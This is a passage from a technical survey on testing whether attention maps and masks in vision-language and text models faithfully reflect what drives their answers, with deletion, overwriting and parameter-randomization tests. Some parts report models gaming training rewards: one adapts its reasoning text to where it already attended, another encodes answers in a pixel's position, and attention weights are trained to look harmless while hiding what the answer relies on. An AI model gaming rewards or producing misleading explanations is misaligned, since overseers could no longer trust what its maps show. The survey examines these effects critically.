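Here `y` is the answer, `c` the on-off values, `ĉ` the graded values, and `H` the remaining uncertainty about the answer. In the digit example, the on-off values leave one bit of uncertainty, since odd and even digits are equally common. An accuracy of 69% means the graded values remove at least 0.11 bits of that uncertainty. For a mask, `c` could be the same mask with every value above 0.5 set to 1 and the rest to 0. Some of the measured leakage would be harmless, since a value of 0.6 on a half-hidden sphere may only reflect uncertainty about the sphere.

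One remedy is to pass on only the on-off values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a large enough set of on-off values can also capture much about an image.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case, in which one network is meant to select the important pixels of an image and a second network predicts the answer from them. When the first network could select only one pixel, the pair still identified handwritten digits with 96% accuracy. The first network recognized the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position. One pixel is enough for this whenever the mask has at least as many positions as there are possible answers, and a 28×28 mask has 784. On CLEVR, however, a mask that used positions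 as a code would often mark the wrong places and score badly. A code made of small differences in brightness on the right objects would not affect the score.

Some researchers consider a degree of leakage useful. In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that real datasets rarely name every concept a task requires, so a model without leakage has to give up accuracy. He also argues that a leaky model can still respond properly when a user corrects its concepts, if its training includes corrected concepts. He accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but points out that an incomplete set of concepts can't fully explain the answer either. This is a reasonable defense of the model as a tool, but it offers little to someone who wants to read a mask as a complete record of what one step passed to the next.

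No published study appears to measure leakage through a module network's masks. The F1 score that Subramanian and colleagues used can't detect leakage, because it treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike and ignores those below 0.5. For example, if `find` gives each of thirty boxes a probability of 0.1, Sum-count returns three, but the F1 score is the same as if `find` had marked nothing.

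## Testing whether the answer depends on the mask

One has to change something to find out whether the answer depends on the mask, because scoring the mask against the objects it should mark can't show this. Three tests change the image, a mask inside the network or the attention weights, and check whether the answer changes. A fourth changes the network's parameters and checks whether the map changes.

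### Deleting the marked region

The deletion test starts with, say, 200 questions that the model answers correctly. The tester removes the region that the map marks, for example by painting over it, and runs the model again. Then the tester restores the image, removes a random region of the same size and runs the model once more. This control is necessary because removing any region of an image can change the answer.

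If removing the marked region changes 60 answers and removing a random region as a control changes 50, the map explains little, because the choice of region makes little difference. If the numbers are 100 and 10, that is strong evidence that the answers depend on what the map marks.

When the gap is small, it matters which answers changed. If the 50 answers that changed with the control region are all among the 60 that changed with the marked region, then ten answers changed only with the marked region and none changed only with the control. If just 20 answers are in both groups, 40 changed only with the marked region and 30 only with the control, a difference that could easily be chance. The tester should therefore record both results for every question.

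Covering a random region of a CLEVR image is a weak control, because the region often contains only floor, and painting over floor rarely changes an answer. Covering another object of about the same size, such as the gray cube in the running question, is a stricter control.

Passing the test shows that the answer depends on the region, but not that it depends on the mask. If the brown cube disappears, any network that uses the image to answer the question should change its answer, whatever its masks look like. This may be why the human maps in Shen's experiment did at least as well as maps computed from the model.

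Counting changed answers ignores smaller changes in the model's confidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, define two measures that include them:

`comprehensiveness = p(full input) − p(input without the marked part)`

`sufficiency = p(full input) − p(marked part alone)`

Here `p` is the probability the model gives to its original answer. Suppose it gives "brown" a probability of 0.90 for the full image, 0.30 without the marked region and 0.85 for the marked region alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Despite the name, low sufficiency means that the marked region is nearly enough by itself.

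For step-by-step masks, sufficiency only makes sense for all the steps together. The last mask in the running question marks the brown cube, but an image that shows only the cube leaves out the sphere that the cube has to be to the right of.

DeYoung and colleagues applied the measures to text models, removing words instead of image regions. They ranked the words by importance, removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and averaged the results to avoid relying on a single threshold. The table shows two of their seven datasets. In one, models judged whether a film review was positive, and in the other, called FEVER, they judged whether a text supported or refuted a claim.

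| Words ranked by | Reviews: comprehensiveness | Reviews: sufficiency | FEVER: comprehensiveness | FEVER: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| Chance | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On FEVER, removing the words with the most attention had barely more effect than removing random words, much like the 60 and 50 in the example above. The model did depend on particular words, because removing the ones picked by LIME had six times the effect. LIME fits a simple model to the network's predictions on altered inputs, which gives it an advantage in a test that alters inputs. On the film reviews, the same type of network with the same type of attention did clearly better than chance, so a result on one task doesn't establish whether attention maps are reliable on another.

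The study also includes a case where attention is plausible but fails the test. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention scored 0.525 for agreement with the evidence people had marked, compared with 0.074 for a random ranking. But attention's comprehensiveness was only 0.010. No other ranking exceeded 0.028, so this rather inaccurate model may not have relied much on any particular words.

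### Overwriting a mask

Testing the mask itself requires changing it inside the network while leaving the image alone. The tester runs the program up to one step, replaces that step's mask with one that marks a different object, and runs the remaining steps. In the running question, the mask for "keep the cubes" marks the brown cube. If the tester moves it to the gray cube, the answer should become "gray".

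| Answer after the change | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| gray | The last step used the location that the mask marked. |
| brown | The last step ignored the mask or got the information from elsewhere. |
| any other color | The mask had an effect, but perhaps only because the new one disrupted the network. |

The test should report how often the answer changes to the one the new mask implies. A change alone isn't enough, because a badly drawn mask can also make the network answer wrongly. CLEVR has eight colors, so random color answers would match the implied one about one time in eight.

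Moving a mask from an earlier step requires more care. Suppose the tester moves the mask for "keep the spheres" to the large rubber sphere, and the gray cube stands between the two large spheres. Both cubes are now to the right of the marked object, so the new mask doesn't imply a single answer. The test needs images in which the new mask implies a single answer that differs from the original one.

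A useful control is to replace the mask with a hand-drawn one that marks the same object, which should leave the answer unchanged. If many answers change, either the network doesn't work properly with hand-drawn masks, or the graded values of the original mask carried information besides the object's location. The tester should find out which before interpreting the main test. TbD-net's Same module takes its reference from the single brightest cell, so if every marked cell in a hand-drawn mask has the value 1, the code has to break the tie.

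In 2017, Johnson and colleagues ran a similar test by exchanging modules. Replacing a "left" module with a "right" one makes the program answer a different question, so any accurate network should change its answer whenever the correct answer changes. The exchange doesn't isolate the effect of what one module passes to the next. They also showed only examples and didn't say how often an exchange had the expected effect.

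The published scores for TbD-net measure how often its answers are correct and whether its masks mark the right objects. Neither score involves overwriting a mask, so showing that TbD-net's answers depend on its masks requires a separate test. This test is fairly easy to set up because TbD-net's modules can run one at a time.

### Replacing the attention weights

The same idea applies to models that use attention weights to average the features of many places or words. The tester keeps the features, replaces the weights with different ones and compares the outputs. If the output changes, it depends on the weights. If it stays the same, different weights can produce the same output, but researchers disagree about whether this makes the original weights a bad explanation.

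The dispute began with text models in which an encoder network reads the text in both directions and produces a vector, called a hidden state, for each word. Softmax attention averages the hidden states, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first randomly shuffled the attention weights of trained models, 100 times for each text. The output often hardly changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words. They then searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering).

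In one negative film review, the model gave most attention to the word "waste". The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the model's output was 0.01 in both cases. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights "waste" is misleading.

One exception was a model that identified diabetes from hospital notes. Shuffling its attention weights did change its positive predictions, probably because a few words were enough to identify the disease. Attention also matched other measures of importance more closely when the encoder processed each word separately. On film reviews, its average rank correlation with gradients was about 0.65 for that encoder and 0.37 for the one that processed the whole text together.

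In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the highest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and compared the effect with that of removing a random weight. Removing the highest weight usually had the larger effect, which supports treating attention as an explanation. But in the vast majority of cases, removing it didn't change the model's decision. Even when the two weights differed by 0.4, the difference in effect was often close to zero.

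They then removed attention weights, starting with the highest, until the decision changed. If attention ranks importance well, this should happen early. For every model with an encoder, the texts where ranking by gradients changed the decision sooner outnumbered those where ranking by attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. For some models, the decision changed only after a large share of the weights was removed. In models without an encoder, the decision changed much sooner, and attention did about as well as gradients or better.

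Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. A film review in their data has 179 tokens on average, and the model condenses them into a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same number. Jain and Wallace searched for new weights separately for each text and cut the link between the weights and the part of the model that computes them, so they did not show that any one model would produce all these alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that another possible explanation does not make the first one false.

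They also checked whether the models needed attention. On two tasks that involved sorting news texts by topic, a model that weighted all words equally did almost as well as one with learned weights. They conclude that for such tasks, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

Their most informative experiment was to train a complete model to imitate the original one's predictions with different attention:

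`loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention`

A larger `λ` trains the new model more strongly to attend elsewhere. The table shows the results for `λ = 0.001`. F1 scores measure the quality of the predictions, and the difference in attention can't exceed 0.69. SST and IMDb contain film reviews, while the other two datasets contain hospital notes.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
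|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Model with different attention | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Difference in attention | 0.646 | 0.576 | 0.623 | 0.615 |
| Simple model using the original weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple model using the different weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| Simple model using equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |

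Such models can therefore exist. On three of the four tasks, a single model attended very differently from the original across all the texts and predicted nearly as well. On the diabetes task, the model kept an F1 score of 0.775 only when the difference in attention was smaller, at 0.409. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that attention is easy to manipulate, but they consider the earlier result considerably exaggerated because searching separately for each text allowed larger differences in attention for the same change in predictions.

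The last three rows give the results behind their main argument in favor of attention. They used each set of weights in a simple model that processes words one at a time. The original weights did better than equal weights on every task. The different weights did much worse than equal weights on the two sets of film reviews. They did better than equal weights on the hospital notes, but fell far short of the original weights for diabetes. This suggests that ordinary training directs attention to words that are useful in themselves. It doesn't show that the weights are faithful, because the original model doesn't process words one at a time. The model with different attention may have read useful information from the hidden states at words that are useless alone.

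Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, explain why changing the weights often has so little effect. Because the final layer is linear and the weights add up to 1, the model's score is a weighted average of the scores it would give each hidden state alone:

`score = α₁s₁ + α₂s₂ + … + αₙsₙ`

Here `αᵢ` is the attention weight of a word and `sᵢ` the score of its hidden state. If all the hidden states have similar scores, the weights make almost no difference:

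| Scores of three hidden states | Result with weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Result with weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.00 | 2.07 |
| 4.0, 0.1, −0.2 | 3.19 | 0.25 |

In one film-review example, most hidden states individually gave nearly the same prediction as the whole text. The encoder had spread the evidence across the words before attention was applied.

Tutek and Šnajder then added a penalty for hidden states that differ too much from the vectors of their own words. On IMDb, the ordinary model had an F1 score of 88.3, which fell by 13.4 points when its weights were shuffled. With the penalty, the score started at 87.1 and fell by 43.3 points. The penalty made the answers depend much more on the weights and lowered performance only slightly. By contrast, adding layers to the ordinary encoder made the weights matter less. With three layers, shuffling them lowered the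 score by only 1.4 points.

Later work supports a limited use of attention. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) estimated how much information each hidden state contains about the output. With a particular combination of encoder and attention, the states with higher weights contained more information, although the ranking was unreliable when the weights were close together. This result doesn't show which words the information came from, which a heat map drawn over the words also requires.

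### What carries over to masks that form a bottleneck

The main lesson for visual reasoning is that a mask can only control information that is still stored at the location it covers. In the networks of Subramanian and colleagues, the box features from LXMERT may already contain information from outside the box, and Layer-count sums these features much as the text models sum hidden states, so the doubts about attention in text models apply to it almost unchanged. They also apply to MAC, which averages image features and has a memory.

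There is better reason to expect TbD-net to pass the overwriting test. Its modules never receive the question, and its image features come mainly from the area around each cell. A cell on the far side of the image probably contains little about the brown cube, so moving the last mask there should remove most of the evidence for "brown". Most modules also multiply the features directly by the mask, whose values don't have to add up to 1. The Same module is an exception because it is designed to use the whole image.

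For such masks, however, searching for alternatives that give the same answer is a poor test. If the image contains a second brown object, a mask on that object also leads to "brown". The network may follow both masks exactly, even though they are completely different. Moving the mask to an object that implies a different answer avoids this problem.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to overwriting, because overwriting separates the mask from the modules that computed it. The objection doesn't affect the claim that later steps use the mask, only claims about how the network arrived at the mask, which the test doesn't address.

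DeYoung and colleagues regard a model as faithful by construction if one part selects snippets of text and another part predicts from those snippets alone. This design guarantees that the prediction depends on the selection, but not that the selected content was the reason for the prediction. The single-pixel experiment of Jethani and colleagues showed that the choice of what to select can itself encode the answer.

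### Randomizing the parameters

Some maps look convincing because they follow the outlines in an image, which an edge detector would do without knowledge of the task. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposes a test for this. The tester draws the map for a trained model, replaces the model's parameters with random ones and draws the map again. If the map reflects what the model learned, it should change.

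For example, the gradient map of the function `f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂` is `(w₁, w₂)`, so changing the parameters changes the map. In a deep network, one can randomize all the parameters at once, randomize the layers one after another until all are random, or randomize a single layer and leave the others unchanged. Randomizing a single layer shows whether the map depends on that layer.

If a random model that has learned nothing produces almost the same map as the trained model, the map is poor evidence about the trained model. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports this result for guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, and for Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The review also describes a related test that replaces the random model with one trained on shuffled labels.

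Whether a method fails can depend on the images, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with several objects, only one of which determined the correct answer. Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the ordinary gradient map. If an image contains a single object, the trained and the random model may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. It is therefore better to run the test on images with several objects, which CLEVR images always have.

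Passing this test shows only that a map depends on the model's parameters. The map can still mark the wrong regions, and even random noise would pass if it depended on the parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps of its image classifier changed considerably when its layers had random parameters. It takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but the test is too weak to support that conclusion.

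The test is rarely informative for masks that a network computes on the way to its answer. TbD-net's modules produce their masks with their own parameters, so randomizing those parameters will normally change the masks. The test is more useful for maps that a separate method computes afterward, such as the gradient maps of Johnson and colleagues.

### What can distort the results

Deleting part of an image creates a picture unlike any the model saw in training, and that alone may change the answer. The control region accounts for some of this, but not if the covered area adds new evidence. Gray is one of CLEVR's eight colors, so a gray square painted over the brown cube might lead the model to answer "gray". The tester would count this as a changed answer, although the model may have mistaken the square for an object.

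Synthetic images allow a better test, because CLEVR's software can render the same scene without the cube or with a green cube in its place. Changing the color is more informative than removing the cube, because the answer should change to a specific new one. For photographs, one can fill the hole in several ways and check whether the result stays the same.

Another option is to train a new model on inputs with the marked parts removed, as the ROAR method does. DeYoung and colleagues mention this but reuse the existing model. Retraining gets the new model used to inputs with missing parts, but it may also learn to use evidence that the original model ignored. The result then shows how much useful information was left rather than what the original model used.

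Changes inside the network can also be unnatural. After removing some attention weights, Serrano and Smith rescaled the rest because the average would otherwise have shrunk toward zero in a way the model never encountered in training. A replacement mask should likewise be close in size and brightness to real masks. Copying a mask that the same module produced for another object is safer than drawing one with hard edges.

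Redundant evidence can make an important region look unimportant. If the question is "Are there any brown cubes?" and the image contains two, deleting either one leaves the answer at "yes". Serrano and Smith give a similar example, in which any of several sentences is enough to show that a text is about sports. So if the answer stays the same after one deletion, that doesn't prove the model ignored the deleted region. The tester can remove both cubes together, or keep deleting regions in ranked order until the answer changes and compare rankings by how much had to be removed.

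The number of possible answers also affects the count. A model that guesses between "yes" and "no" once the evidence is gone will keep its original answer about half the time, so the probabilities used for comprehensiveness are more informative than the count of changed answers. For a model that writes whole sentences, the count can be too high because almost any edit can alter the wording, so the tester needs a rule for when two answers count as the same.

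Finally, later steps can compensate for a changed mask. Suppose the tester replaces the mask for "find large things" with one that marks the whole image. The next two steps now keep the small metal sphere as well as the large one. The brown cube is still to the right of the large sphere and the gray cube is still to the left of both, so the answer remains "brown". The network may still use the mask for size, because this image gives the same answer with or without that step. The test should use images in which skipping the step would change the answer.

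A module may also have learned to correct flawed input, since modules train on each other's errors. The tester can detect this by drawing every mask after the one they changed. If they move the mask to the rubber sphere and the next mask still marks the region to the right of the metal sphere, the module that produced the next mask has recovered the original object from somewhere else. If the later masks follow the change and only the answer stays the same, the cause is in the steps that have no masks.

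## What training the masks does to their value as evidence

A map may agree with the regions people mark because the model's designers trained it to. They usually do this to improve the model's answers, and sometimes to make its reasoning easier to follow. For either purpose, the training changes what the agreement is evidence of.

### The training objective

Designers hope to stop a model from guessing answers out of habit, such as "snow" for what covers the ground, by also training it to attend to the regions that people consider relevant. In general form, the objective is:

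`total loss = answer loss + λ × disagreement with the human regions`

The weight `λ` sets how much the disagreement counts. Suppose `λ` is 0.5 and the disagreement is the share of attention that falls outside a human-drawn box. A model with an answer loss of 0.10 and 30% of its attention inside the box has a total loss of 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.45. If the share inside the box rises to 90% and the model's answers stay the same, the total falls to 0.15. The model can therefore achieve most of the possible reduction in loss without changing how it answers.

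Some methods compare people's regions with the attention weights, and others compare them with a gradient map.

### Gains from random regions

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested whether the human regions caused the gains reported for such methods. It studied two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, which both train gradient maps. HINT penalizes a model for ranking image regions differently from people. SCR penalizes it if the correct answer is more sensitive to an unimportant region than to an important one.

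The researchers applied both methods to UpDn, a network that attends over boxes from an object detector. They used VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets, so a model that relies on the common training answers does badly on the test. They then repeated the training with the wrong regions, inverting people's importance scores in one version and assigning scores at random in two others.

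| Regions used in training | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn alone) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. The versions of each method also tended to get the same questions right and wrong, with an overlap of about 90% or more.

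Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra penalty helped by making the model rely less on which answers were common in training. "No" is more common than "yes" in the training set but less common in the test set. HINT with relevant regions raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but on counting questions only from 12.0% to 13.8%. Accuracy on the training set fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. On VQAv2, where relying on common training answers still helps, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

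To check this explanation, the researchers dropped the regions and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, toward zero. With the penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model scored 48.9% on the VQA-CPv2 test.

HINT brought the model's maps somewhat closer to people's. Training on relevant regions raised the rank correlation from 0.011 to 0.102, compared with 0.051 for training on fixed random regions. But even after training on relevant regions, the region that most influenced the model's answer was among the three most relevant for only 29.76% of its correct answers. Higher accuracy after such training is therefore no evidence that the model has learned to use the right regions.

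*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that tests of region supervision have been unfair, because many questions lack the visual information a model needs to use the right region. Labels can also be wrong. On GQA, matching objects to boxes by position marked 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the objects' content also had to match. Poor labels could explain why relevant regions did no better than random ones, but not why random ones helped so much.

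### The reply in VisFIS

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, showed that human regions can improve accuracy if training uses them in more ways. Their objective adds four terms to the answer loss:

- The model should answer correctly when only the important boxes remain.
- It should be uncertain when only the unimportant boxes remain.
- Its gradient map should match the human regions.
- Its gradients should be close to zero on unimportant boxes.

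The researchers removed a box by replacing all its features with −1. They tested UpDn on three datasets, including CLEVR-XAI, a version of CLEVR with exact outlines of the relevant objects. Each dataset had an ordinary test set and a shifted one, in which the language patterns differed from those in training. The table gives the accuracy on both:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
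| Answers only | 71.4% / 36.8% | 51.8% / 31.8% | 37.5% / 28.8% |
| VisFIS, human regions | 72.8% / 43.8% | 54.8% / 34.9% | 38.8% / 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random regions | 69.7% / 33.3% | 49.8% / 29.9% | 37.2% / 27.5% |

With random regions, VisFIS did worse than training on answers alone, so the gains came from the human regions. But part of the 7-point gain on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test was possible without them. A model trained on images with random boxes removed reached 39.1%, and VisFIS scored 4.7 points higher. The objectives of HINT and SCR did not significantly improve on such baselines in these experiments. Ying and colleagues also tried supervising UpDn's attention weights directly, but stopped after early experiments suggested it did not work.

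Full VisFIS had the highest accuracy on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test, but not because its maps agreed better with people's. The rank correlation between model and human maps was 0.29 after training on answers only, without human regions, 0.37 after adding just the term for matching maps, and 0.23 with full VisFIS.

The researchers then examined about four million individual predictions and measured each map's faithfulness by removing or keeping the boxes it ranked highest. Among the most faithful maps, the model was right about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with people and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, agreement had essentially no relationship with accuracy. These are correlations, as the researchers point out, but they suggest that agreement is evidence about the model's reasoning only if the map has first passed a faithfulness test.

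### Saliency-R1

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to VLMs that write out their reasoning before answering. They first built a map of how information flows from the image through the reasoning to the answer.

A VLM gives every possible next token a score, and each attention head adds to that score. Each head adds a sum of the earlier tokens' content, weighted by attention, so one can calculate how much each image token adds directly to the score for "brown". The map shows only the positive contributions. It also leaves out indirect effects, such as those through the layers that process each token separately.

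To include the reasoning, the method replaces the attention weight between an image token and an answer token with a product. It multiplies the weight from the image token to a reasoning token by the weight from that reasoning token to the answer token, then adds up the products for all reasoning tokens. Suppose there are two image tokens, one on the brown cube and one on the floor, and two reasoning tokens:

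| | Weight on the cube | Weight on the floor | Weight the answer gives this token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning token "cube" | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning token "so" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The traced weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.31 for the cube and 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the floor. The method calculates these weights separately within each head of each layer, but in the model, information must pass through at least two layers to get from the image to a reasoning token and then to the answer. The traced weight is therefore only a rough estimate, and Gong and colleagues call this part of the method heuristic.

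They describe the reasoning tokens as a bottleneck, but that is true only of the traced map, which does not show that the answer tokens can also attend to the image directly.

Training used 8,080 questions with boxes around the relevant part of each image. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and training made the responses with above-average rewards more likely. A response could earn one point for a correct answer, one for the required format and up to one for the share of the map's total value that lay inside the box. If the contents of both image tokens in the example count equally and the box contains only the cube, the reward for that share is 0.31/0.38, or about 0.82.

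The formula can give a high reward to a model that bypasses its written reasoning, although Gong and colleagues expect such a model to get a low one. If the answer token gave both reasoning tokens a tenth of the weight and took the rest of its information directly from the image, the traced weights would be 0.031 and 0.007, and the reward would still be 0.82.

Saliency-R1 raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score over nine benchmarks by 1.5 points compared with the same training without the map reward. More than half of that gain came from SalBench, a test of finding the odd one out, where the score rose from 56.5 to 63.7. A model trained on the map reward alone, with no reward for correct answers, came within 0.6 points of the full version. This could mean that these questions mostly require looking at the right region. Given the results with HINT and SCR, a control trained with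 random boxes would also be useful, but the reported ablations do not include one.

### What Saliency-R1 tested

The trained model's maps agreed better with people on two measures of plausibility. The average share of the map inside the box, which is the quantity that the map reward targeted, was 19.3% for the original model, 25.3% after training without that reward and 30.1% with it. In a small user study, 12 people rated ten of the trained model's maps 4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the original model's.

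Gong and colleagues tested faithfulness by intervention on a model that had not had this training. They removed the pixels that the map ranked highest and measured how much less likely the model's original response became. On image captions, removing 5% of the pixels left 71% of the normalized score, compared with 76% for the best competing method and 84% for raw attention weights. This supports the basic method of drawing the map, but it can't show that the maps stayed faithful after training rewarded them for falling inside boxes.

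The researchers tested the trained 7-billion-parameter model differently, by adding noise either inside or outside the human boxes. At the weaker noise level, noise inside the boxes lowered its accuracy by 16.4 points, compared with 10.0 for the original model, so the trained model seems to depend more on those regions. The researchers also report that background noise hurt it less. But in their published results, its accuracy fell at least as much as the original model's in every condition, so it may simply be more sensitive to noise.

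The noise test is also limited as a test of the maps. People's boxes determined where the noise went, so the result provides no evidence about images where the map and the box differ. And because the test compared the trained model with the original, other parts of the training could have caused the change.

Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, retrained Saliency-R1 on a newer model and tested it on 25 benchmarks. They also trained versions of their own method, which rewards attention to the objects that each reasoning step mentions:

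| Target of the attention reward | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No attention reward | 63.5 |
| Human boxes (Saliency-R1) | 63.6 |
| A fixed rectangle in the center of the image | 63.4 |
| Objects mentioned in the question | 63.3 |
| Objects mentioned in the reasoning | 64.3 |

On this broader set, human boxes made almost no difference on average, although SalBench again improved, from 59.8 to 62.7.

The reward for matching the reasoning unexpectedly made the model's responses shorter, from 230 to 150 tokens on average, and led them to refer to larger regions. When the researchers gave the old and new models identical text, the two attention heads used for the reward put 46.2% of their attention on the regions mentioned in both models. Across all heads in that layer, the share rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%. Berger and colleagues conclude that the model mainly adapted its text to where it was already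 attending. Someone who saw that the maps fit the reasoning better might wrongly conclude that the model had learned to look more carefully.

### When agreement is the training target

If a model wasn't trained to agree with people, high agreement is at least a clue, since the model may need those regions. If it was trained to agree, a simpler explanation for a high score is that the training worked. This problem remains when the model is tested on new images, because a high score there only shows that it has learned to attend to the expected places in those images too. The same caution applies to the F1 scores of the modules that Subramanian and colleagues trained on correct boxes.

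*Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) reports that designers can deliberately train attention weights to look harmless while the answer still depends on the input those weights hide.

Showing whether the answers depend on the marked regions therefore requires a separate test on the trained model, such as the deletion test. That test also loses its value if it was already used in training. Ying and colleagues trained a model only to be uncertain without the important boxes, and it apparently learned to be uncertain whenever any boxes were missing. Its average confidence without the important boxes fell from 55.2% to 4.2%, which on its own would suggest strong dependence on the right regions. But its accuracy with only the important boxes also fell, from 48.8% to 10.8%. A control that removes an equal number of unimportant boxes would also expose this problem.

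*Faithful-MR1* (2026) also uses an intervention in training. It first trains a special token to put 80% of its attention on human boxes. It then masks those boxes, finds the words in the response whose probabilities change most, and rewards correct responses in which the model attends to the image much more at those words than elsewhere. This reward has a better basis than agreement alone because it depends on how the image affects the model's output. However, it counts attention to the whole image, so the model can earn it while attending to the wrong object. After training, a high ratio of image attention at those words to image attention elsewhere would again show mainly that the training had worked.

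Another approach is to find out which attention heads matter before training them. In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) ranked the heads of a 4-billion-parameter VLM by how strongly they attended to the evidence. Switching off the top four lowered accuracy by 13.2 points more than switching off four random heads in the same layers. The researchers then trained the top ten to attend more to the relevant object than to a background area of the same size. After identical reinforcement learning, this model's accuracy was 1.8 points higher than that of a model trained without the attention loss (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.9).

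The comparison with otherwise identical training isolates the effect of the attention loss on accuracy, which the noise test in *Saliency-R1* could not do. But the 13.2-point difference was measured on the model before this training. Training may change which heads the answers depend on, so anyone using the trained heads' maps as evidence should switch those heads off again in the finished model.

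## Attention maps in vision-language models

A vision-language model has no modules that output masks, so seeing where it attended requires building a map from its attention weights. This involves choosing a word, layers and heads, and different choices can produce very different maps for the same answer.

### A map for one generated word

A VLM divides the image into patches and turns each patch into an image token. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a widely studied open model, uses 576 image tokens, one for each cell of a 24×24 grid. The model processes the image tokens together with the question and then writes its answer one token at a time. At each position, every attention head gives a weight to each token up to that point, and a softmax makes the weights add up to 1.

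Suppose the model answers the running question with "brown". The map for this word consists of the weights from the text position just before "brown" to the 576 image tokens, because a transformer predicts each token from the position before it. The weights at "brown" itself help predict the next token. If a word spans several tokens, one can average their maps.

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so this one word has 1,024 maps. A common way to get a single map is to average them:

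`map(i) = average of A(ℓ, h, i) over the chosen layers ℓ and heads h`

Here `A(ℓ, h, i)` is the weight that head `h` in layer `ℓ` gives to image token `i`. The last step is to arrange the averages in the image's grid and enlarge the resulting map. Some models split the image into tiles or merge neighboring tokens, and the code has to undo this or the attention will appear in the wrong place.

Averaging across heads can hide the ones that matter. If two of 32 heads each put 80% of their weight on the brown cube and the other 30 each put 1% there, the average is only 6%. Using only the relevant heads avoids this, but they have to be identified first. *AnswerMap* (2026), which compares several kinds of map, tried choosing heads separately for each image, without a set of calibration examples, and the resulting maps were no better than noise.

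The choice of layers matters too. Liu and colleagues, who found in 2025 that VLMs often attend to the right evidence when they answer wrongly, compared layers by how well their attention matched human boxes. The table gives the AUROC, for which chance is 0.5:

| Layers averaged | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.682 | 0.594 | 0.513 | 0.554 |
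| All | 0.759 | 0.685 | 0.570 | 0.618 |
| Second half | 0.780 | 0.795 | 0.676 | 0.681 |
| The best-matching tenth | 0.836 | 0.852 | 0.791 | 0.812 |

The researchers found the best-matching tenth of layers by scoring every layer on images with human-drawn boxes, and about 100 images were enough. Like training on human regions, this selection favors maps that look right to people. The model's answer doesn't necessarily depend on the selected layers, and checking whether it does requires an intervention.

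Attention is also divided between image tokens and text tokens. In LLaVA-1.5, an image token gets less weight on average than a text token in every layer, although the balance shifts toward the image in deeper layers. If a head puts only 5% of its weight on the image and the plotting code rescales that 5% to fill the color scale, the map looks as definite as one from a head that puts 60% there. Printing the image's total share of the weight next to the map helps readers tell the two apart.

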